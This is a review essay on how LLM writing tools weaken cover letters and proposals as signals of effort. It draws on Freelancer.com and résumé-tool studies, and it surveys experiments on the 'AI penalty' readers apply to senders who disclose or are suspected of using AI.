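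Able workers may also respond by doing more. Suppose applicants can keep improving a letter with AI, and each improvement takes an able worker 0.1 units of effort and a less able one 0.2. After one improvement, the employer still can't tell them apart. Sixteen would take the less able worker 3.2 units, more than the prize is worth, and the able worker 1.6. The employer can then tell them apart again, but the able worker puts in more than the 1 unit the old letter took. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows in a much fuller model that easier imitation can raise the standard this way, and that the extra work can outweigh what AI saves. This is theory, and nobody has shown that it is happening with cover letters.

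### The argument and where to test it

Applied to writing in general, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Writing a good message took effort or skill.
2. People who showed that effort or skill tended to be more careful or more able.
3. Readers relied on good writing to judge the sender.
4. LLMs remove most of the cost.
5. So readers can learn less about a sender from a well-written message.

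If good writing was never good evidence, AI can't have spoiled it, so the years before ChatGPT matter as much as the years since.

The best data come from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In April 2023, the site launched a tool that writes a proposal in one click from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Researchers could see who had used the tool, but employers couldn't.

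*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Both studied the same website and the same tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied separate markets, though they measured tailoring in different ways.

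### Before ChatGPT, tailoring was a real but faint signal

Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and applying. To measure tailoring, they had an LLM answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general quality, including grammar and a professional tone.

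The five job-specific answers counted double, but they counted as zero if the worker had copied almost the whole text from another of their own proposals. The final score ran from 0 to 18 and averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT.

Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal. But when the same worker spent twice as long, the proposal's tailoring score was about 0.4 points higher, so a more tailored proposal was some evidence of more time spent.

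Galdin and Silbert tested the second premise by checking how the work turned out. Hired workers who had spent twice as long on their proposals were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating, after allowing for price and reputation. Higher tailoring scores also went with better results, but on their own they explained only about 1% of the variation. The true link may be stronger, because the researchers couldn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, and an employer who hired someone despite a poor proposal may have had another good reason to hire them.

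Employers did rely on tailoring, as the third premise requires. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price.

But Galdin and Silbert detected a willingness to pay only for the job-specific part of the score, not for the part that covered grammar, tone and general relevance. This limits what the study shows about polishing, which mostly improves grammar and tone. The Freelancer tool generated whole proposals, including the references to the job that used to show that a worker had read the post. Someone who reads the post, writes a proposal and then asks an LLM to fix the English removes much less of the evidence that these employers used.

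### What the tool changed

Proposals written with the tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9, more than twice the old average. The link with effort also reversed, so the longer a given worker spent on one of these proposals, the lower it scored. One likely reason is that the tool's drafts referred to the job post so thoroughly that editing could only reduce the score.

Workers who put more time into their applications still did better work, by nearly the same margin as before. But the tailoring score no longer predicted good work, so employers couldn't use it to find those workers. By 2024, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored was worth only as much as a $15 price cut.

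The proposals' tailoring scores varied more after ChatGPT's release than before it. Messages can therefore lose their value as evidence of effort without becoming more alike, because readers can't judge effort from differences that don't reflect it.

Cui and colleagues could better isolate the tool's effect on tailoring because only workers on certain membership plans had access to it. They compared the change in these workers' proposals after the launch with the change in other workers' proposals. They measured tailoring by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

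Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals were the most generic gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between them and better writers, much as in the worked case.

Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5.2%. This result assumes that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and fairly small departures from that assumption make it disappear. The effect on tailoring holds up under much larger departures.

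The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had already hired on the site in the months before the tool launched discounted tailoring more than other employers did. Some of the change may have come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks before the tool.

The link weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool, and by 36% even for those written without it. Some of the latter were probably written with ChatGPT. But the lost signal also harms people who don't use AI to write. A worker who had studied the job post and written every word would have received less credit for it, because the employer couldn't tell.

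### How much workers edited

Workers sent over 75% of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button. Only about 5% took five minutes or more. Workers who had written more tailored proposals before the launch spent longer editing.

When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing a draft, their chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the editing caused this, since workers may take more care over jobs that suit them.

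If the editing did help, employers were still finding signs of effort in AI-assisted proposals. They may have noticed, for instance, a sensible question about the job or a correction to something the tool had misunderstood. Neither would necessarily raise a score based on shared words. The fourth premise would then be too strong, because AI makes it easy to mention the job but possibly not to say something useful about it.

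### What employers used instead

As tailoring became less useful, employers relied more on workers' records. After the launch, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site, based on past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. They regard this result as preliminary because their data end five months after the launch.

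Galdin and Silbert reached a gloomier conclusion by simulation. They used the data from before ChatGPT to estimate each worker's ability and the lowest price at which the worker would take a job. Then they calculated whom employers would hire if proposals contained no information about ability at all:

- Employers would hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often.
- They would hire workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.
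- Average wages would fall by 5%.
- The share of jobs filled would fall by only 1.5%.

In this simulation, able workers can no longer show their ability. They also tend to need higher prices, so they do badly when employers choose on price. Reputation helps them only a little, because visible characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers end up about as well off as before, since they get less able workers for less money.

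The simulation describes an extreme case. Real employers still paid something for tailoring in 2024, and they can look for new evidence, such as a short test task. "Ability" here means only the ability that a proposal could reveal, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from how much effort workers chose to put in.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cui and colleagues found that the number of hires hardly changed, and it hardly changes in the simulation either. The simulated harm comes from which workers get the jobs, and Cui and colleagues didn't measure ability directly. But if employers had started hiring much worse workers in 2023, the number of unfinished projects would probably have risen, and it didn't.

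Relying more on reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no reviews. A good proposal used to be one of their few ways to compete with established workers. Vaccari's model includes another kind of evidence, a supervised work trial, in which AI can't easily stand in for the worker. A trial gives newcomers a chance, but it takes everyone far more time than reading a proposal.

### When errors say little about ability

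The opposing view is that polish removes misleading cues. A reader may blame mistakes on carelessness when they have another cause, such as writing in a second language.

Suppose a careful applicant makes one mistake in a letter, a careless one makes four, and writing in a second language adds three more. A careful second-language writer and a careless native speaker will then make four mistakes each, and an employer who counts mistakes will treat them as equals. An AI tool that corrects everything removes this unfairness. It also hides the difference between careful and careless native speakers, because it can't correct only the mistakes that come from writing in a second language. Whether the employer ends up better informed depends on what else the letter contains.

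*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) tested this on another large online labour market. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people signed up to look for work there, and the researchers gave a random half of them a writing tool for their profiles, which serve as résumés. The tool underlined errors and clumsy phrases and suggested corrections, but it couldn't write new paragraphs, so it was closer to polishing than the Freelancer tool was.

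Profiles written with the tool had 5% fewer errors for their length. Within a month, employers hired 3.3% of the people who had the tool and 3.1% of those who didn't, a relative increase of 8%. Among people who found hourly work, those with the tool earned 10% more per hour.

Employers who hired people with artificially improved profiles didn't appear to be disappointed, as they should have been if good writing had been a valuable signal of ability. On a private ten-point scale, they rated workers who had the tool 8.56 on average and those who didn't 8.63, a difference that could easily be chance. They were also about equally likely to rehire workers from either group.

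Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing mainly helps employers see what an applicant can do, which they call the "clarity view". In their model, any able worker can produce a résumé that proves their ability, but doing so takes more effort for some than for others, for reasons unrelated to ability. A tool that reduces that effort lets more able workers prove what they can do. Less able workers gain nothing, because better sentences can't supply experience they don't have.

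The ratings are weaker support for this than they look. Employers would have hired most of these workers without the tool, which accounted for only about 7% of hires in the group that had it. If those extra hires had been rated a full point lower on the ten-point scale, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, too little for the experiment to detect. They could therefore have been somewhat worse than the other workers, though not dreadful. The experiment also took place before employers had much reason to doubt well-written profiles. In the version published in 2025, Wiles and colleagues describe writing more cautiously, as an imperfect signal of ability.

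Together with the Freelancer studies, the experiment suggests that correcting a text differs from supplying its content. Correction keeps an applicant's own facts and makes them easier to read, but a generated proposal can appear to show the attention to the job that used to set some applicants apart.

LLMs may not even make a message clearer. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. According to a working-paper version by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, the letters had fewer grammatical errors but were harder to read because the LLMs used longer words.

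### Second-language and dyslexic writers

People who write in a second language have the most to gain if polish removes noise. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the tool reduced errors most for jobseekers from countries where English isn't the main language. Their chance of finding work rose by 8.4%, compared with 7.4% for jobseekers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. These figures are too close to establish that the tool helped second-language writers find work more than it helped others.

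*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) provides more direct evidence on what readers can learn. In experiments on hiring and start-up investment, the researchers gave some applicants and founders access to ChatGPT and measured how accurately employers and investors judged them. Access lowered accuracy by 4 to 9% overall, consistent with the costly-signal argument, but improved it for people from non-English-speaking countries.

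Their theory explains how both can happen. AI makes expertise harder to judge if it helps non-experts more than experts, and easier to judge if it helps experts more. For example, an expert engineer with poor English knows a lot but struggles to express it, so help with the language reveals the expertise. Someone with equally poor English but no expertise has less to reveal, so the same help benefits them less.

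The same reasoning should apply to many dyslexic writers, whose spelling may be a poor guide to how well they can repair a machine or manage a budget. None of these experiments examined dyslexic writers separately, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

How much an error reveals also depends on the job. Spence noted that a signal can be good for one kind of work and useless for another. A copywriter's typing errors are relevant to copywriting. Wiles and colleagues had too few professional writers among their hires to tell whether polished profiles misled those writers' employers.

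### Why colleagues depend less on the wording

More than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's data came from workers who had never worked for the employer they were applying to. Sam, by contrast, has seen whether the project lead comes to meetings prepared and admits mistakes, so Sam doesn't need to infer this from how an email is worded.

Spence similarly limited his theory to people who apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Their signals are credible because of the effort or money they take to produce. Colleagues do build such a reputation. A lead who writes "I've checked every figure" without having done so will probably be found out, and Sam will trust the next such claim less. That risk gives Sam some reason to believe the statement, even though an LLM could have written it with no effort from the lead. Employers on Freelancer.com also began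 to rely more on reputation, giving more weight to reviews of past work.

The argument about costly signals is weakest for routine messages between close colleagues, who rarely judge each other's ability by the wording of a note that a meeting has moved. The argument is stronger when the reader knows little about the sender, as with a new employee, a colleague in a distant office or a junior analyst whose reports go to a director they have never met. These senders may have few other ways to show what they can do.

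AI polish also makes wording less reliable as a quick check on content. Suppose a manager receives budget reports from two departments. One department's reports used to have typing errors and unfinished sentences, so the manager sensibly checked its sums twice. Now both departments polish their reports with AI, and both read perfectly. The careless department's sums are no better, but the manager no longer has that warning. The manager can still ask each department to explain three of its figures in a meeting. Their explanations are better evidence than tidy prose, but hearing them takes half an hour instead of a glance.

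Some messages, such as apologies and thank-you notes, matter mainly because of the effort they took. A reader who suspects AI in such a message may doubt the sender's sincerity as well as the effort. A detail the tool couldn't have supplied, such as the Saturday Sam spent on the interface section, still shows some effort.

Losing a signal can also leave people better off. In one of Spence's examples, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and education costs productive workers half as much. If half the workers are productive and employers can't tell them apart, everyone earns 1.5. If employers instead require 1.5 units of education for a wage of 2, a productive worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25. The others earn 1, so both groups are worse off than they were without the signal.

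Office writing can involve similar waste. If everyone on a team spends twenty minutes perfecting each update because a plain one would look lazy, the team spends a lot of time producing evidence of effort that it may hardly need. Polishing with AI could save that time, provided colleagues stop treating smooth wording as proof of work. If they instead expect longer and more elaborate updates, as in Vaccari's model, they will lose the time again.

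## How readers judge a sender they know used AI

A reader can like a message but think less of its sender. Sam might find an email from the project lead clear and courteous, then think less of the lead after learning that an LLM wrote it. Researchers call this drop in opinion the AI penalty. A reader can also think a message is badly written without thinking less of its sender, as when a friend's texts are full of typos but the friend seems just as kind.

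To measure the penalty, researchers usually give all readers the same text and tell only some of them that AI helped write it. Any difference in ratings beyond chance then comes from what readers were told.

### Professional but less sincere

Anthony Coman of the University of Florida and Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California have run two large studies of AI-written work emails. In the earlier one, *Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, they had 887 working adults rate emails offering a correction, congratulations or an apology. ChatGPT or Google's Help me write had produced each email, but the researchers told only some participants that AI had written it.

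In *Should you use AI to write work emails?*, Alsup (2024) reports that participants rated AI-assisted emails as professional, effective, efficient, confident and direct whether or not they knew AI had been used. Knowing slightly lowered ratings of sincerity and caring for all the ChatGPT emails and one of the Google ones. Participants were still willing to send such emails themselves. People who often used AI at work were more likely to find AI-assisted writing authentic.

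For their next study, published in 2025, Cardon and Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time American professionals, according to Dolan's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (2025). Each participant read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Some imagined that they had sent it, and others that their supervisor had. AI's contribution ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* reports that the researchers pointed out which passages came from AI.

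The table shows how participants judged supervisors. The figures come from Dolan's article and the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

| Share of participants who agreed that | Little AI help | Heavy AI help |
|---|---|---|
| the supervisor was the author | 93% | 25% |
| the supervisor was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| the email was professional | 95% | 69–73% |

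(The 25% is for emails shown without the supervisor's prompt.) Coman says that medium levels of help also put a manager's trustworthiness at risk.

Participants rated the heavily assisted emails as effective as the others, and sometimes slightly more effective. But many were disappointed or frustrated that AI had written most of a supervisor's email. Some called this lazy, insincere or dishonest, and some said a manager should be able to write a simple email unaided. Even so, most participants were comfortable with a supervisor using this much AI for such an email.

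Cardon's remark that light editing carries "almost no penalty" is reassuring for someone who only uses AI to polish. A full rewrite is harder to classify because the sender supplied the content, as with light editing, but the model may have replaced every sentence.

Part of the gap in the table may come from the wording of the emails. The University of Florida says participants rated different versions of the message, so some may have preferred how the lightly edited one was written. The gap might also have been much smaller for a note about a change of room, because a congratulation depends on the sender's feelings more than most work emails do.

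People were more lenient about their own use of AI than about a supervisor's, and rated their own about the same whether AI had done a little of the writing or most of it. Cardon suggests that people assume they would check their own email and make sure it sounded like them, but imagine that a manager didn't want to take the time. Because no group judged an equal, the study can't show whether participants were harsher on supervisors because they were other people or because they were of higher rank. Still, managers who judge how an AI-written email will be received only by whether they would mind having sent it themselves will probably expect too favourable a reaction.

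### When the sender only refined the text

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested a condition close to polishing in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. They had 547 people read a text in favour of remote work by someone called JT, presented as either a work email or a social media post. The researchers then told participants either that JT had written it alone, that an AI tool had written it without JT's help or oversight, or that JT had partly written it and used AI to "refine and present their thoughts".

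Participants who read the work email rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.53 out of 7 when JT wrote it alone, 5.38 when AI helped, and 4.11 when AI wrote all of it. The difference between the first two ratings could easily be chance. For the social media post, however, help from AI reduced trust from 5.59 to 4.80. Sahebi and colleagues report a penalty for AI-assisted writing in general, but they found no clear loss of trust in the case most like a polished work email.

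Participants were also about as willing to rely on the information when AI had helped JT as when JT wrote alone. AI help made JT seem slightly less authentic, meaning less likely to stand by the views in the text, but the drop was far smaller than when AI wrote everything.

The researchers excluded participants who misremembered who had written the text. This removed 4% of those told that JT had written it alone, 18% of those told that AI had helped, and 22% of those told that AI had written all of it. Such uneven exclusions can distort a comparison, but the results were the same when the researchers included everyone.

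The score of 4.11 probably exaggerates the penalty for generating an email with an LLM, because JT hadn't checked the text. Someone who corrects the LLM's draft has done more than JT did.

The 5.38 may be too encouraging for other kinds of message. JT was giving an opinion on working from home, whereas thanks or an apology depends on the sender's feelings towards the reader. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 readers, found that learning AI had been involved lowered opinions of the writer's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, especially in social and emotional writing. The effect was weaker when the writer's own effort remained visible.

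### Less effort or less authenticity

One explanation for the penalty is that readers think the sender made too little effort. Another is that the words aren't the sender's own, so they may not express what the sender thinks or feels. A third possibility is that readers treat the message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, without holding the AI use against them.

If readers judge a sender by effort, they should react as badly to help from another person as to help from AI. Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University and colleagues tested this in an experiment on friendship. According to a summary in Wan and Hwang's *From Content to Strategy* (2026), friends who used AI to write or change a message seemed to have put in less effort, which can lower satisfaction with the relationship. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports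 no significant difference between help from AI and help from another person in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty about the relationship or how appropriate the help seemed. Readers apparently minded that the friend had handed over the task, whether to a person or to AI.

Evidence from work tasks points the other way. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that workers who use AI expect and receive lower ratings for competence and motivation. In the most relevant experiment, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They thought the AI users were lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than either of the other groups. The employee's age,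 gender and occupation made no difference.

A colleague's help saves effort too, so saved effort can't fully explain this result. Perhaps asking a colleague seems like less of a shortcut because it leaves the asker owing something in return. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said he feels "like I owe them a favor" when he asks people for help, but not when he uses AI. The two experiments also differed in what the help was for, since Reif and colleagues described work in general and Liu's participants were judging a friend.

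How people judge a sender who used AI depends a good deal on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues with 3,935 British participants. Participants saw people who used AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy. They were far less critical of people who used it for computer code or schedules, although AI saves effort there too. For personal messages, the negative judgments remained even when users finished the text themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it.

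Claessens and colleagues conclude that effort matters partly because of what people infer from it. Someone who spends little effort on an apology seems to care less about it and mean it less. The effort and authenticity explanations are therefore hard to separate, and both resemble the costly-signals argument, in which readers value effort as evidence.

### Apologies and blame with an AI label

Most experiments on the penalty use messages that should make the sender look good, such as thanks and apologies. If a label saying that AI helped makes the sender of an apology seem less warm, readers may be taking AI use as a sign of coldness, or they may just be giving the apology less weight. Messages that make the sender look bad can distinguish these explanations. If readers take AI use as a sign of coldness, the label should make a sender who blames others look even colder. If they only give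 the message less weight, the label should do no further harm and might even help.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with 399 people. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In the first study, people at a community meeting criticised the plan harshly, and John then sent a text that either apologised for his own suggestions or blamed the participant's. In half the conditions, the researchers added a label saying that AI had helped with parts of the message.

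Participants then rated, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely), whether a warm person would ever communicate as John did, and whether a cold person would. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how strongly the message pointed to warmth:

score = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

Suppose a reader rates an apology 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one. The score is 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.75, so the apology is good evidence of warmth. If the reader rates it 6 for both, the score is 0.5, and the apology is no evidence either way. A score below 0.5 is evidence of coldness.

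Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the blame 0.39. With the label, both scored 0.50, as though readers had learned nothing about John's character from either message. Only the fall for the apology was statistically significant. The rise for the blame could have been chance, as each group had only about 30 people.

The second study added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged, and asked 280 people directly how warm he seemed. The table gives their average ratings out of 7.

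| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly lowered the ratings for thanks and apologies. The small rises for bragging and blame were not significant.

For warmth, these results favour the weaker-evidence explanation. If readers took AI use itself as a sign of coldness, the ratings for bragging and blame should have dropped too, and they had room to fall because they started near the middle of the scale. The further claim that AI makes blame look less cold is less certain, because the averages moved that way in both studies but never by enough to rule out chance. The label may also have made John seem a little colder and the blame a little less his own, so that the two effects cancelled out.

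The explanation doesn't work as well for competence. The label lowered John's average competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09, and Khadpe and colleagues found no clear sign that the drop depended on the kind of message. Here, readers do seem to have counted AI use against him. Of the 145 reasons they gave for why he had used it, 73 were that he needed help finding the right words, while only 11 were that he was lazy and 9 that he had little regard for the other person. So the two drops may have different causes, one being that readers could learn less about John's feelings from a labelled message, and the other that they took the label as a sign he needed help with his writing.

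These readers judged John less harshly than Cardon and Coman's participants judged supervisors. John was a friend, the label said only that AI had helped with parts of the text, and 52 of the 145 reasons concerned his situation, such as a lack of time or a delicate subject. Such reasons apply less to a manager congratulating a successful team.

The results suggest that Sam would give the project lead less credit for an openly AI-assisted thank-you than for one written without AI, but that AI help with a complaint would not make the lead seem colder. Using AI for either message might make the lead look like a poor writer.

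### When using AI looks like effort

Some people see a sender's use of AI as a sign that the sender cares. Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people who had asked AI how to handle their relationships. Most regarded another person's use of AI for this as genuine effort. One woman nearly cried when she found out that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. "My mom was working so hard to get closer to me," she said. A few disagreed, including one who called it perfunctory and another who saw it as a shortcut.

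This is weak evidence about polished emails. The interviewees were 19 to 30 years old, most were Chinese, and all used AI for this purpose, so they had reason to think well of it. Nobody interviewed the people who received their messages. Most importantly, the interviewees were talking about AI that advises someone on what to say. They generally disliked having it supply the wording in close relationships but were happier with this at work, where they wanted to be polite and avoid mistakes.

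The interviews are also compatible with the idea that readers value effort. The mother had spent time thinking about her daughter, and the AI conversation was proof of it. Pressing the Polish button takes much less time. If the lead spent twenty minutes asking an LLM how Sam might take a complaint, Sam could reasonably find that considerate, but only if Sam knew about it.

Experience with AI also changes how people judge others for using it. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate did. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. According to Dolan, the penalty disappeared in the last experiment when the job was digital, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited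 to it.

That result offers senders limited reassurance, because the participants were choosing someone to send emails to other people. An employer may well want the emails done quickly, but the recipient may want to feel that the sender gave the message some thought.

The penalty for using AI may shrink as more people use it, if familiarity softens readers' judgement. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how workers respond to colleagues who perform better with AI, argues that knowing someone uses AI reveals less about them once the tools become standard. That seems likely for competence, since few people now think worse of a colleague for using a spellchecker. It is less clear that an apology would regain its value, because readers who know that everyone uses AI still can't tell who meant what they sent.

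### Readers who know the sender

Nearly all these experiments asked people to imagine a sender or judge a stranger, which is still the usual method. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), for example, 248 knowledge workers read short scenarios about colleagues and said they would feel less connected to those who used AI and less inclined to ask them for help. Scenarios let researchers change one detail at a time, but participants don't have to keep working with the person they judge.

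Studies of real relationships are rarer, and none of those below concerns polished emails between colleagues. The closest is a field experiment by Choudhury (2024), in which a company's employees tried to distinguish their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on the executive's earlier communications. They were right 59% of the time. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed AI had written them, even if the executive had.

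The employees may have found an answer unhelpful first and then guessed that AI wrote it. But in a second study, which used chief executives' public statements and a general audience, people rated answers lower when they were labelled as AI-written, whether or not AI had written them. So the penalty can extend to the message as well as the sender, although participants in Cardon and Coman's studies thought the AI-assisted emails were just as effective. The source may have mattered so much in the second study because people who ask a chief executive a question presumably want that person's own judgement.

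For *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, Zhang, Geng and Qi (2026) asked 406 Chinese students to think of a real classmate who had used AI. The more the classmate relied on it for academic work, the less warm, competent and trustworthy the classmate seemed. The correlations were weak (−0.15, −0.15 and −0.19), and AI use accounted for less than 4% of the differences in trust. AI use had no significant direct link to trust when the classmate seemed to understand AI well.

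Coworkers may also act on such judgements. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, Wu and Jiao (2026) report a survey with 375 responses in which people gave less help to colleagues who seemed to work more with AI. They tended to see these colleagues as lazy or, more importantly, as trying to avoid responsibility for the results.

Both surveys concern AI use in general, and neither can establish causation. For example, someone who already dislikes a colleague may be quicker to notice that the colleague uses AI. Still, the surveys suggest that the penalty applies to real people as well as imaginary ones.

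The penalty may well be smaller among people who know each other, a possibility Reif mentioned to Dolan. The scores from the John study show why, if we simplify by treating the ratings as probabilities. An apology that scores 0.75 is three times as likely to come from a warm person as from a cold one (0.75 ÷ 0.25). A stranger who thinks the sender equally likely to be warm or cold will therefore be 75% sure the sender is warm after reading it. With the AI label, the apology scores 0.5, so the stranger stays at 50%, which is 25 percentage points lower.

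If Sam is already 90% sure that the lead is a warm person, the odds are 9 to 1. An unlabelled apology triples them to 27 to 1, or about 96%, while a labelled one leaves them unchanged. The label lowers Sam's final estimate by only about 6 points because Sam's opinion is based mostly on other things.

A new manager whom the team knows mainly through email has more to lose. If each apology or thank-you counted as separate evidence, three unlabelled ones would raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 96%. Three labelled ones would leave it at 50%, so the manager would have to earn the team's good opinion another way, such as by talking to people.

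## Suspicion, disclosure and what colleagues expect of each other

In most experiments on the AI penalty, researchers told readers that AI had helped with a message, but colleagues rarely get such a notice. The sender might disclose that an LLM polished an email, the reader might suspect it from the wording, or the reader might not think about AI. The penalty depends heavily on which of these happens.

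### When nobody mentions AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, compared all three situations. In their first experiment, 647 American adults imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter from a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers edited them minimally.

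Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. They were divided into four groups that differed in what they knew about the email's origin. The table shows each group's average impression of Alex, on a scale where 0 is roughly the average across all participants.

| What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
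| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Knowing that a chatbot had written the email lowered opinions of Alex by 1.69 standard deviations, a very large effect. But people who heard nothing about AI judged Alex about as favourably as people who knew that Alex had written the email. The difference was only 0.07 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

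Raising the possibility of AI, without confirming it, lowered opinions by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the group who knew that Alex was the writer. Zhu and Molnar used this drop to estimate how suspicious these readers were. If *p* is the probability that a reader gives to AI, their model predicts:

impression when unsure = *p* × (impression of an AI user) + (1 − *p*) × (impression of a human writer)

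The averages in the table give a *p* of about 19%, so readers judged Alex as if there were a one in five chance that a chatbot had written the email. They may have thought the chance was higher but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing someone seems worse than being a little naive.

Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, because 45.7% of their participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That is fair for the readers who heard nothing about AI, since they made no allowance for it, but less clearly so for the unsure readers. Participants had used a chatbot for messages on an average of only 2.25 days out of 14, and probably wrote other messages unaided on those days, so one in five may be close to the right figure for a randomly chosen email.

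Seven months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 other Americans and new messages, including a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. In an article for The Conversation, Molnar reports that even people who often use AI assumed that a person had written the message when nobody mentioned AI, although he had expected them to be warier. They judged admitted AI use slightly less harshly than other people did.

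These experiments used imaginary senders and wholly generated messages. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to polishing. They had two models refine six real posts from before 2020, with instructions ranging from "Refine this post" to a request that also asked for a new idea. Each of 214 people rated one original post and three altered versions of other posts, all unlabeled. The altered posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which is practically no difference.

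Afterwards, participants guessed whether AI had altered each post. They were right 49% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance. But they suspected AI in 43% of the altered posts and 22% of the originals, so they could detect something once asked to look. Telling the model to avoid sounding like AI didn't make its posts any harder to spot.

### When readers start to wonder

Older research seems to show that readers are much more suspicious. In another paper called *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked participants to rate hosts on a site like Airbnb from their profiles. People had written every profile, but the researchers led some participants to believe otherwise.

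In one study, half the participants believed AI had written all the host profiles, and half believed the hosts had written them. Both groups gave the hosts an average trust score of 66.6 out of 100. In another study, participants believed AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Jakesch and colleagues named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

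Participants might have distrusted a host first and only then suspected AI. To check, the researchers picked out profiles that earlier readers had found either typical of AI or typical of a person. Participants who believed that hosts had written everything trusted the AI-like profiles slightly more than the others. Among participants who expected a mixture, the AI-like profiles scored 3.1 points lower than the others. The gap was 4.4 points when labels identified the AI-like profiles as AI-written, and 5.0 when participants had to guess the origin of each profile before rating the host.

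This agrees with Zhu and Molnar's results better than it first appears. Everyone who expected a mixture had read about the AI system and watched a short video of it at work. The comparable readers in Zhu and Molnar's study, who knew that either Alex or a chatbot might have written the email, also marked Alex down, while those who were told nothing about AI did not. So the replicant effect seems to depend on something that makes the reader think of AI, beyond general knowledge that many people use it.

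It is harder to explain why hosts lost no trust when AI had supposedly written every profile, while Alex lost a great deal for using a chatbot once. One possible reason is that the site gave its tool to all the hosts, so using it revealed nothing about any one of them, whereas Alex had chosen to hand over the writing. A host profile is also less personal than a thank-you from a friend.

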